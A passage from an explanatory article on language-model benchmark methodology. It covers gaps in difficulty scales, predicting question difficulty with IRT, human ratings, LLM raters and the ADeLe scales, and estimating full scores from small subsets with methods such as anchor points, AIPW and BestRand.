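| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |

The table shows six of the 25. A benchmark for routine work might reasonably consist mostly of easy questions, so a large distance is not in itself a defect.

### Gaps in the scale

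The last column gives the largest gap, which is the longest stretch of the scale with no questions. Sun and colleagues worry that a developer could miss progress there during training. They prove that if a model improves only within a stretch no wider than the largest gap, in the worst case no test based on the benchmark can detect the improvement more often than it raises false alarms. Repeating the same questions does not help. If the improvement covers a wider stretch, at least one question must fall inside it, and enough repetition will reveal the change.

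Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least a tenth of the scale, which is unsurprising for the smallest ones. If 30 questions were spread at random between 0 and 1, with one at each end, the largest gap would average about 0.14, more than the 0.119 for AIME 2026.

Sun and colleagues cite HumanEval as evidence that larger benchmarks have gaps too, but the method may be partly responsible for those gaps. Twelve models with four attempts each at a question can produce only 49 different totals of right answers, from 0 to 48. Since the one-parameter model uses only the total, HumanEval can have at most 49 distinct difficulties, however many questions it contains. These difficulties are furthest apart at the ends of the scale.

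The rescaling can also create gaps. Suppose 30 questions have difficulties evenly spaced from −2 to 2, with each gap about 3% of the range. Adding one question at 4, perhaps because its answer key is wrong, opens a gap of 33% and squeezes the others together. The worst-case theorem also allows an improvement to stop abruptly at the edges of the gap, which is unlikely to happen in training. In the one-parameter model, a rise in ability improves a language model's chances at every difficulty.

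The researchers developed BenchFill to fill the gaps. It tries to create a question whose difficulty is at the midpoint of a gap. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrites existing questions of similar difficulty, and GPT-5.4 checks the answers. The original models then attempt the valid versions, and the researchers estimate each version's difficulty while keeping the models' abilities fixed. The versions closest to the target difficulty become examples for the next round. The process runs for up to eight rounds, and human experts review the final choice.

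BenchFill added three new questions to each of eight benchmarks, which reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 33%, close to the 35% achievable with perfectly placed questions, compared with 18% for a simpler rewriting method with the same budget.

Sun and colleagues also trained three models to improve at difficulties inside a gap, each on a different year's AIME. None of the models improved significantly on the original 30 questions, but adding one BenchFill question made all three gains significant. The reported averages imply that success on the added questions rose by 72, 84 and 100 percentage points. Nearly all the evidence of progress therefore comes from one question per test, which is not enough to tell whether the model improved on other questions of the same difficulty.

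### Whether uniform is a sensible default

Sun and colleagues propose a uniform target for cases where nobody has specified a better one. They prove that only this target always preserves the full average difference in accuracy between two models across the difficulty scale, even when nobody knows at which difficulties the models differ. Any other target would understate the difference if it were concentrated where that target has little weight.

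The proof assumes much of its conclusion, because it defines the average difference by weighting equal stretches of the scale equally. If it instead fixed the average difference over the questions users ask, the same reasoning would favour the users' distribution.

Whether a benchmark counts as uniform also depends on how the difficulty scale is spaced. If difficulty were measured by rank, every benchmark without ties would be uniform. IRT takes its spacing from the logistic curve, which is a convention. An analyst could stretch the upper part of the scale for both abilities and difficulties, adjust the curve to match, and get identical predictions, but a different set of difficulties would then count as uniform. The rescaling also puts each benchmark's easiest question at 0 and its hardest at 1, so a uniform set of olympiad problems and a uniform set of school problems may not overlap in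 difficulty at all.

There is some practical evidence for spreading difficulty more evenly. Sun and colleagues removed questions from eight mathematics benchmarks to make the difficulties more uniform, then compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the models' average scores on the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of questions at random raised it only to 0.895. More than half the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and the correlations for three others did not change. A more even spread may correct a benchmark whose ranking differs greatly from those of similar benchmarks, but agreement with other mathematics benchmarks does not make the mix of difficulties right for a particular user. A company that has kept a record of its customers' questions can estimate how difficult they are and use that distribution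 as the target instead.

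## How well difficulty can be predicted

A company that wants to know how difficult its customers' questions are could run a dozen models on each one and fit an IRT model to the results. Predicting difficulty from the question alone would be much cheaper. It would also let a tester reweight a model's benchmark results to match the customers' mix of easy and hard questions, as long as the customers' hard questions are about as hard as the benchmark's.

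Forecasts also change how much of a score counts as luck. Standard errors based on random draws treat all variation between questions as chance. If *x* is the model's average score on a question and *z* is the forecast difficulty, that variation has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x\mid z)\big].$$

A forecast of difficulty explains only part of the variation in a model's chance of success from question to question. A tester can remove that part from the standard error by drawing a set number of questions at each forecast level. With 200 questions, unlimited attempts at each, and chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error is 2.0 points. A forecast that explains 36% of the variance lowers it to 1.6, and one that explains 75% lowers it to 1.0. The variation that the forecast misses still counts as chance,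 even if a better forecast would explain it.

### Human judgement

GPQA labels its questions as hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level. When NIST estimated how difficult the GPQA-Diamond questions were for 22 models, all three groups had nearly the same median difficulty. They differed most clearly in spread, which was widest for the undergraduate questions and narrowest for the expert ones. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Filtering may also have contributed, because the questions selected for GPQA-Diamond probably vary less in human difficulty than the full set, which makes any relationship with the labels harder to see.

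Exams that many students have taken measure human difficulty better than writers' labels do. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave such exams to about 20 models. The exams included English reading tests, the SAT (a US college admission test), and 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each tried by more than 300 medical students. They estimated each question's difficulty for the models with a one-parameter IRT model. These estimates agreed poorly with the questions' difficulty for students, and many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models. Part of the disagreement may be noise, because 20 models with one attempt each can sort questions into only about 20 levels, and all questions that every model answers correctly fall into the same level.

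Difficulty for people matches difficulty for models more closely on tasks with a wide range of difficulty that researchers can control. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with addition and anagrams in which models' success rates fell along a logistic curve as a measure of the tasks' difficulty for people increased.

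People can also judge difficulty for models directly. WinoGrande is a test of common sense in which the solver fills a blank by working out what a sentence refers to. According to Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, human annotators agreed with the models' results about which of two WinoGrande questions was harder in 73.4% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. If judged and actual difficulty both follow bell curves with correlation *ρ*, the expected share of pairs in the same order is

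$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

An agreement of 73.4% implies a correlation of 0.67, so human judgement would explain about 45% of the variance in difficulty. This is an upper limit only for human judges, though Cui and colleagues treat it as a limit on prediction in general. A program could in principle exceed it, but none of those they tested came close.

### Human completion time

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Romero and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that models succeed less often on longer tasks and that a logistic curve describes the relationship well. If a task takes a person time *t*, such a curve has the form

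$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\log_2(h/t)\big),$$

where *σ* is the logistic function from IRT. The time horizon *h* is the length of task that the model completes half the time, and *β* is the drop in log-odds each time the length doubles. With a horizon of eight hours and a *β* of 0.6, a model would complete 86% of one-hour tasks and 14% of 64-hour tasks.

The time a task takes humans stays the same, but the chance that the newest models complete it changes quickly. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. With a *β* of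 0.6, if this year's best model completes a task half the time, next year's would complete it 88% of the time. A forecast from completion time therefore needs a new estimate of *h* for every new model.

Completion time is also less useful for sorting the questions within a typical benchmark, because most exam questions take minutes, whereas METR's tasks vary enormously in length. Time also mixes the difficulty of each step with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks, although no single step is hard. Someone also has to time suitable people on each task, and Romero and colleagues object that METR's times come from a very specific group.

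### Language models as judges of difficulty

A language model can rate a question's difficulty in seconds. Most research on such ratings comes from education, where the aim is to predict how hard a question will be for students before any of them see it. Li and colleagues gave each model the question and the correct answer and asked for a difficulty rating. The rank correlation between these ratings and students' results averaged 0.28 overall, with averages from 0.13 on a medical exam to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. Stronger models were not reliably better at predicting difficulty. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34.

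The models' ratings clustered at the easy end of the scale, as if the models overestimated the students. Telling a model to imagine a weak, average or strong student did not reliably fix this. Averaging the ratings from all the prompts did raise the mean correlation to 0.35. The models agreed with one another more than with the students. Averaging the models' ratings can cancel the errors that differ between models but not the ones they share.

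Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, found a similar pattern with 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, classified as easy, medium or hard from students' results. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement with these levels. It is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises confusing easy with hard four times as heavily as a mistake of one level. GPT-4.1 reached 0.578 without examples. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on questions with known levels, reached 0.625, but it was tested on only 217 questions, so the gap is about one standard error. GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty and, like the other recent reasoning models, did very badly on the hard questions.

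These studies show that language models are poor at predicting what students find hard, but they don't show whether the models could predict their own mistakes. Li and colleagues found that a model's difficulty ratings were hardly better than chance at distinguishing the questions it answered correctly from those it got wrong, which they describe as a lack of introspection. But the models were rating difficulty for students, with the correct answer in front of them, which is a different task from predicting whether they could solve the question themselves.

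### Text and internal states

Cui and colleagues tested several ways of predicting how difficult questions are for language models. They used the results of about 5,000 models on GSM8K and WinoGrande, and of 3,811 models on six logic and table tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They estimated each question's difficulty with a one-parameter IRT model, then tried to predict the difficulty of held-out questions.

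Three of Cui and colleagues' methods turn text into numbers to predict difficulty. The first uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The second uses a hidden state, a list of the values inside a language model as it processes a text, taken here at the last token of the question. In both methods, a simple regression predicts difficulty from the list. For the third, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict difficulty directly.

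They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 rate questions after seeing ten examples with known difficulties. In their own method, a language model compares hard and easy questions and writes explanations of the difference, such as "the solver must set up an equation". A second model marks which explanations apply to each question, and a regression predicts difficulty from the marks.

The table gives *R*², the share of the variance in difficulty that each method explains. It is 0 for a method that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse.

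| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard tasks | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.36 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Hidden state of Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 text embedding | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5's ratings | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Written explanations | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

An *R*² of 0.37 leaves most of the variation in difficulty unexplained. On GSM8K, the typical error of the best method was 1.44 on the log-odds scale. If the method predicts that a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, an error of that size means the actual chance is 19% if the question is harder than predicted, or 81% if it is easier. However, *R*² can understate how well a method ranks questions, because a method that ranks them well but spaces them badly gets a low score.

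The high figures for BIG-Bench Hard may overstate how well the difficulty of individual questions can be predicted. Three of the six tasks are the same kind of ordering puzzle with three, five or seven objects. A program that only recognised which task a question came from might predict much of the difference in difficulty, even if it couldn't tell which of two questions from the same task was harder.

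An advantage of the written explanations is that researchers can test them. GSM8K questions in which each result feeds into the next calculation were 1.5 units harder on the log-odds scale than the others, and the 1% with apparently faulty reference answers were 3.7 units harder. Cui and colleagues then had a language model edit questions so that they fit an explanation or stopped fitting it. One edit added shirts to a shopping trip that already included shorts, trousers and shoes. On GSM8K, edits intended to make questions harder lowered accuracy by 15 points, and those intended to make them easier raised it by 32 points. These results are stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but they come from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The study also lacked a comparison with edits that should not affect difficulty, which would have shown how much rewriting alone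 changes accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also reduced the questions' embeddings to a few dimensions and found that easy, medium and hard questions were mixed together. They conclude that the meaning of a question is probably not enough to predict its difficulty level. But the reduction keeps the directions in which questions vary most, which may reflect topic more than difficulty. Their best predictor, ConvBERT, used only text.

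Cui and colleagues used hidden states from one small model to try to predict difficulty for thousands of others. Predicting a model's success from its own internal values is a separate problem. Researchers have trained language models to do this by adding an output that estimates the chance of success before the model answers. Such methods require access to those internal values, which companies rarely give to outside testers.

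### Discrimination and calibration

*R*² suits forecasts of difficulty. A forecast of whether a given model will answer a question correctly is a probability, and the outcome is either right or wrong. Researchers usually judge such forecasts in two ways.

Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Suppose a model answers four questions correctly, with forecasts of 90%, 80%, 70% and 40%, and fails a fifth with a forecast of 60%. Three of the four successes had a higher forecast than the failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random forecasts have an average AUROC of 0.5.

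Calibration is how closely the forecasts match the actual success rates. Among questions with a forecast of 80%, the model should succeed on about 80%. To measure this, researchers sort the forecasts into groups and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\bar f_k-\bar y_k\big|,$$

where group *k* has *n*ₖ of the *n* questions, an average forecast of *f̄*ₖ and an actual success rate of *ȳ*ₖ. Halving every forecast in the example would leave the AUROC at 0.75, but the average forecast would be 34% for a model that got 80% right. Conversely, forecasting a model's average accuracy for every question is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but has an AUROC of only 0.5.

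A predictor that gives a model's exact chance of success on every question can still have an AUROC well below 1. If those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The remaining errors occur because the model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another, and no information about the question can remove them.

A predictor can also do well on both measures while learning only which benchmark a question came from. Suppose a model gets 90% on one benchmark and 50% on another of the same size. A predictor that forecasts a 90% chance of a correct answer for every question in the first and 50% for every question in the second is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.74. Within either benchmark its AUROC is 0.5, so it cannot rank questions from the same benchmark by difficulty. Researchers have to test a predictor on benchmarks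 it has not seen to find out whether it relies on this shortcut.

### Rating questions on 18 scales

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) describes each question by what it requires of the solver. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) defined its 18 scales in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality, or how unusual the question is, and volume, or how much work it involves. Unusual questions are less likely to have appeared in training data, and getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and is highest for open-ended questions that nobody could answer by luck.

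Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 for no demand to 5+ for very high demand. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look. It might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 can answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. The researchers based these proportions on rough education statistics and did not check them by testing people. Romero and colleagues later calibrated the scales with results from school and reasoning tests, but they had a language model estimate how the world's population would have done on the same questions.

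The questions came from 20 benchmarks comprising 63 tasks, mostly from 2024 conference papers. The researchers took up to 500 questions per task, for a total of 21,996. They removed questions that GPT-4o flagged as mislabelled, subjective or ambiguous, then those for which two language models graded GPT-4o's answer differently, leaving 16,108. The results therefore apply to questions with clear answers, which are probably more predictable than the messier ones that users ask.

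GPT-4o rated every question on every scale, one scale at a time, producing 289,944 ratings. For each rating, it received the scale's instructions, which described each level and gave three example questions per level, and it reasoned step by step before choosing a level. Five of the researchers rated 900 cases by hand and discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is conventionally good, GPT-4o's agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.86. This shows that the instructions are clear enough to apply consistently, at least for people who helped write them.

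Zhou and colleagues then ran all the questions on 15 models, ranging from Babbage-002, which got 10% right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. For each model, they trained a separate random forest that uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts questions through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above level 3.

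### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues compared ADeLe with two predictors that work directly from the text. One was a random forest using GloVe, an older kind of word embedding. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict whether a given model would succeed. They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks withheld from training, and on whole benchmarks withheld from training.

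On familiar tasks, ADeLe's AUROC averaged 0.84, about the same as the fine-tuned Llama model's. Its calibration error was 0.01, compared with 0.04 for Llama and 0.03 for GloVe. On new tasks, AUROC fell to 0.81 for ADeLe, 0.79 for Llama and 0.74 for GloVe. On new benchmarks, ADeLe's AUROC fell to 0.75, with a calibration error of 0.04, and the other two lost considerably more. These averages give more weight to models with higher accuracy.

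ADeLe's lead over Llama is small on new tasks and clearer on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute its success there to general scales, which make the predictor less likely to rely on incidental features of the text. Another reason may be that GPT-4o, which rated every question for ADeLe, is a far stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B.

GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B and applies the figure to new tasks. This appears to be a misreading of the AUROC, which is not a percentage of correct predictions and was measured on familiar tasks.

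Differences between benchmarks could account for much of that 0.88. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on ChemLLMBench, a set of chemistry tasks, to 99% on date arithmetic. If all 20 benchmarks were the same size, a predictor that gave each question GPT-4o's accuracy on the benchmark it came from would have an AUROC of about 0.81. A random forest can partly infer a question's benchmark from ADeLe's ratings, because benchmarks have distinctive patterns of demands. The results on withheld benchmarks are therefore the most informative, but if the test combines questions from several withheld benchmarks, part of the score still comes from telling harder benchmarks from easier ones.

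In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues show how much each kind of information adds:

| Ratings in the predictor | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

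Three ratings that contain almost no information about a question's subject were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks. They were much less predictive on new benchmarks, as one would expect if they worked partly by identifying a question's source. Six ratings predicted almost as well as 19 on new benchmarks, so the full set is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

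The supplement also tests a formula that combines a model's estimated abilities with a question's demands and needs no further training. It converts the difference between ability *a*ᵢ and demand *d*ᵢ on each scale into a probability of success, *σ*(*a*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ), and averages these probabilities. The 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues gives the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is too low. The four probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, yet their ordinary average is 67%. A geometric mean, which low values pull down further, is still 52%. The best version of the formula had an average AUROC of 0.76 but a calibration error of 0.11, so the trained predictors are much better for estimating success rates.

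### Changing the rating model and the tested model

ADeLe's ratings depend on the language model that supplies them. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, agreement with the human consensus fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 and the predictions were about as good. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, agreement fell to 0.74 and the predictions were moderately worse. The method therefore needs a capable rater, but not a particular one. It is harder to tell whether a model can reliably rate questions it can't solve, because the collection has very few good questions at level 5 or above.

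GPT-4o rated the demands, helped decide which questions to keep, helped grade the answers, and was also one of the models tested. This could have made its results easier to predict, but the effect is probably small, since Llama 3.1 405B was nearly as predictable.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results on new benchmarks to the 20 benchmarks leaving many combinations of demands uncovered and having too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. They suggest that broader coverage could make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and new benchmarks may also be hard in ways that none of the 18 scales describes.

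Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, were harder to predict. With the six most useful ratings, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.81 for GPT-4o but only 0.67 to 0.71 for four small reasoning models from DeepSeek. Which ratings mattered most also varied by model family. Logical reasoning ranked second for predicting Llama models and fifth for OpenAI's, but outside the top ten for DeepSeek's. A predictor fitted to one family may therefore work poorly on another family or a newer generation.

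Zhou and colleagues reply that only the predictor needs replacing. A question's ratings do not depend on which models have tried it, so a tester can run a new model on the same questions and then fit a new predictor in seconds. This is an advantage over IRT, whose difficulty estimates can shift when the group of models changes. But the newest model with a dated version in the experiment was o1 from December 2024, and stronger models leave fewer failures to learn from. A model that answered 97% of the questions correctly would fail fewer than 500. The researchers checked 100 graded answers by hand and found that about 2% of the grades were wrong, so for such a model, grading mistakes could be almost as common as genuine failures. Predicting its performance would require harder questions and probably more accurate grading.

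Calibration matters more than discrimination for predicting a model's score on a new mix of questions. The average forecast for a set of questions differs from the actual score by at most the calibration error on that set, so an error of 0.04 on withheld benchmarks limits the error in the overall score to about four points. This limit applies only to the questions taken together, because errors on individual benchmarks can cancel out. If a predictor forecasts 70% for every question in two equally large benchmarks, and the model scores 90% on one and 50% on the other, the combined calibration error is zero. A company whose questions all come from one field in effect has a single new benchmark, so it would have to run the model on some of its own questions to measure the forecast error.

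## Estimating a score from a subset of questions

Large benchmarks take so much computation that testers often run a model on a small share of the questions and estimate the full score from its answers. Testing one model on HELM, a collection of benchmarks, takes more than 4,000 hours of processor time, according to *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024).

This sampling problem is unusual because researchers can check their estimates against the true score. A benchmark has a finite number of questions, so they can take a model that has already attempted all of them, estimate its score from only 50 of its results, and compare the estimate with its full score. The difference shows how well those 50 questions represented the benchmark.

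### Random subsets and anchor points

The simplest method is to choose questions at random and report the model's average score on them. Suppose a model answers 70% of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions correctly. With a sample of 100 questions, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, and the estimate differs from the full score by about 3.7 points on average. This method doesn't require results from other models.

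Past models' results can help because many questions are partly redundant. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, studied 87 combinations of models and prompts on six language benchmarks. For many pairs of questions, the models that were confident in the correct answer to one were also confident in the correct answer to the other. Vivek and colleagues calculate this correlation for every pair, then split the benchmark into clusters of questions that are strongly correlated with a central question, the anchor point. A new model answers only the anchors. If cluster *k* contains *N*ₖ of the benchmark's *N* questions and the model scores *y*ₖ on its anchor, the estimate is

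$$\hat s=\sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,y_k .$$

If the clusters contain five, three and two questions, a model that gets only the anchors of the first and last clusters right has an estimated score of 70%. The method assumes that the new model follows the same patterns as the old ones. Vivek and colleagues found that correlations measured on the BERT family of models did not generalize well to other families.

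Maia Polo and colleagues cluster questions by their IRT parameters instead, which describe how hard each question is and which abilities it requires. They also use IRT to fill in the missing results. Once the new model has answered a subset *S*, they estimate its abilities, calculate its chance *p̂*ᵢ of answering each remaining question correctly, and combine these with the actual results:

$$\hat s_{\text{IRT}}=\frac1N\Big(\sum_{i\in S}y_i+\sum_{i\notin S}\hat p_i\Big).$$

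Their final estimate is a weighted average of this figure and the anchor score. They fitted the method on three quarters of a set of 395 models, then estimated the MMLU scores of the rest from 100 questions, with an average error of about 2 points. For the model in the example above, a random subset would need about 330 questions to match that average error. The method also worked when they tested it on the newest quarter of the models. But Maia Polo and colleagues warned that a rapid increase in capabilities could cause larger errors, and recommended updating the questions and IRT estimates with results from newer models.

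### When the new model is stronger

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how well methods for estimating benchmark scores work when new models are better than past ones. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using results from 83 to 448 models per benchmark. Each method could use all the past models' results, but each new model's results on only 50 questions. In one experiment, they split the models into past and new at random. In the other, the past models were the weaker half and the new models were the top 30%. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

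| Method | Average error, similar models (points) | Average error, stronger models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random subset | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random subset with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor points, weighted by cluster size | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| IRT method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression methods predict the full score from a weighted sum of the new model's results, with weights fitted to the past models' full scores. They were the most accurate for models similar to the past ones, even when the subset was random, so careful selection mattered less than learning how the subset's results related to the full score. For stronger models, they were by far the least accurate methods in the table. With 200 questions, regression on a random subset still had an error of 11.1 points, compared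 with 2.0 for the simple average. The IRT method was no longer more accurate than the simple average for these models, but it wasn't much less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues found that most methods' errors grew as a new model's pattern of successes and failures became less like the past models'. One reason is that regression gives a weight of zero to any question that every past model failed, because it cannot relate results that never varied to the full score. A stronger model that solves such a question therefore gets no credit for it. The regression also penalizes large weights, which pulls estimates towards the past models' average.

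Clustering questions by past models' right and wrong answers fails differently, because it puts all the questions that every past model failed in the same cluster. Suppose these questions make up 30% of a benchmark, and a new model solves half of them and all of the other questions. Its true score is 85%. But one anchor represents the whole 30%, so the estimate will be either 100% or 70%, depending on whether the model solves that anchor. A random subset of 50 questions would include about 15 from this group, and the standard error of its estimate would be about 5 points.

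AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method that beat the simple average for stronger models. Like prediction-powered inference, it corrects predictions by their average error on a sample. If *f*ⱼ is the new model's result on question *j* as predicted from past models' results, and *S* is a random subset of *n* questions that the new model actually answered, the estimate is

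$$\hat s=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{j\in S}(y_j-f_j).$$

If the predictions average 60% over the benchmark and 58% over the subset, the subset was slightly harder, so the method adds two points to the model's score on it. A model that gets 70% of the subset right is therefore estimated to score 72% on the benchmark. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise, but the correction largely prevents them from making it consistently too high or too low. For stronger models, AIPW beat the simple average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, with an average improvement of 12.6%. Kawano and colleagues recommend a related method that also estimates how much weight to give the predictions, so useless ones have little effect.

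Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats a random subset twice as large, even for similar models. Their average results contradict this for similar models but support it for stronger ones. For similar models, the simple average of 100 random questions had an error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.7 to 2.9 for the regression methods with 50 questions. For stronger models, the simple average with 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50.

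Regression methods have since become more accurate. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) selects questions that are informative about the full score without duplicating one another, and uses a regression that takes pairs of questions into account. With results from 30 past models and 5% of the questions, this method was more accurate than existing ones. But this kind of regression still can't use questions that every past model failed, so solving them would not raise a stronger model's estimated score.

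### The smallest difference a subset can detect

Testers often care less about two models' exact scores than about which model is better. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore measures the minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD), which is how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark must be for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. The paper uses results from 366 models on MMLU and 470 on each of MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA.

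With 10 questions, anchor points did best, but the smallest difference they could detect between models was 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro and at least 6 on the other two benchmarks. On MMLU, the smallest detectable difference was 12.5 points for the IRT-based selection from *tinyBenchmarks* and 20 for a random subset. With about 250 questions, random subsets were competitive with the selection methods on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could detect differences of 2 points or less. These experiments split past and new models at random, so the advantage of anchor points on tiny subsets might not hold for stronger models.

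Anchor points improved less as subsets grew. When Yauney and colleagues selected 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 47% of the clusters contained a single question, while the largest 10% contained half of the questions. A few anchors therefore had a large effect on the score.

For random subsets, statistical theory gives a rough formula for the MDAD. If exactly one of two models answers correctly on a share *v* of the questions, the smallest difference that *n* questions can rank correctly 80% of the time is about

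$$0.84\sqrt{v/n}.$$

When *v* is 20%, the required difference is 2.4 points for 250 questions and 1.2 points for 1,000. This standard is lenient, since one ranking in five can be wrong. Miller's calculation of benchmark length also limited false alarms to 5%, which requires a difference more than three times as large for the same number of questions.

Small subsets are especially unreliable for comparing models with similar scores. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each. On MMLU-Pro, 51% of the pairs differed by at most 5 points, but no method could reliably detect differences below 5 points with 25 questions. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, and 21% of the pairs differed by at most 2 points.

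### Why random subsets sometimes miss

An unlucky random subset tends to misjudge many models at once. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, explain this by the correlation *ρ* between different models' results on the same questions. If a draw includes too many easy questions, nearly every model's score goes up. For *M* models with the same standard deviation *σ* across questions, the average of their errors has a standard deviation of

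$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}}\;\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}} .$$

Testing more models on the same subset reduces only the part of the formula divided by *M*. If a tester draws 200 questions from a benchmark of 1,000, with *σ* = 0.4 and *ρ* = 0.4, the shared error has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, however many models are tested. About one in 20 draws will shift the average score by more than 3 points from its value on the full benchmark. This shift largely cancels out in comparisons between models.

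Ling and colleagues designed BestRand to avoid unrepresentative random samples. To choose *n* questions, the method draws a random pool of 4*n* and runs five existing models on it. It then draws 128 random subsets of *n* questions from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. The new model answers this subset, and its average score is the estimate.

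Across 44 text benchmarks, BestRand reduced the average error from 2.11 to 1.73 points when the subset contained 20% of the questions. A random sample of about 27% of the questions would give the same improvement, according to the formula for random sampling. Running five models on the pool costs as much as four complete runs of the benchmark. If all models cost the same to run and no earlier results are available, BestRand therefore saves money over the larger random sample only once a tester has evaluated more than 50 new models.

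BestRand also had a lower average error than random sampling when the new models were stronger, newer or from other families. Anchor points and the *tinyBenchmarks* method did worse than random sampling in all of these tests. BestRand uses past models only to choose among random subsets, so if their results are irrelevant to the new model, the subset it chooses should be about as good as a random one. However, every method in the comparison had results from only five past models, which puts methods that need a lot of data at a disadvantage. With hundreds or thousands of past models, BestRand was only comparable to the strongest alternatives.

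### Choosing each question in turn

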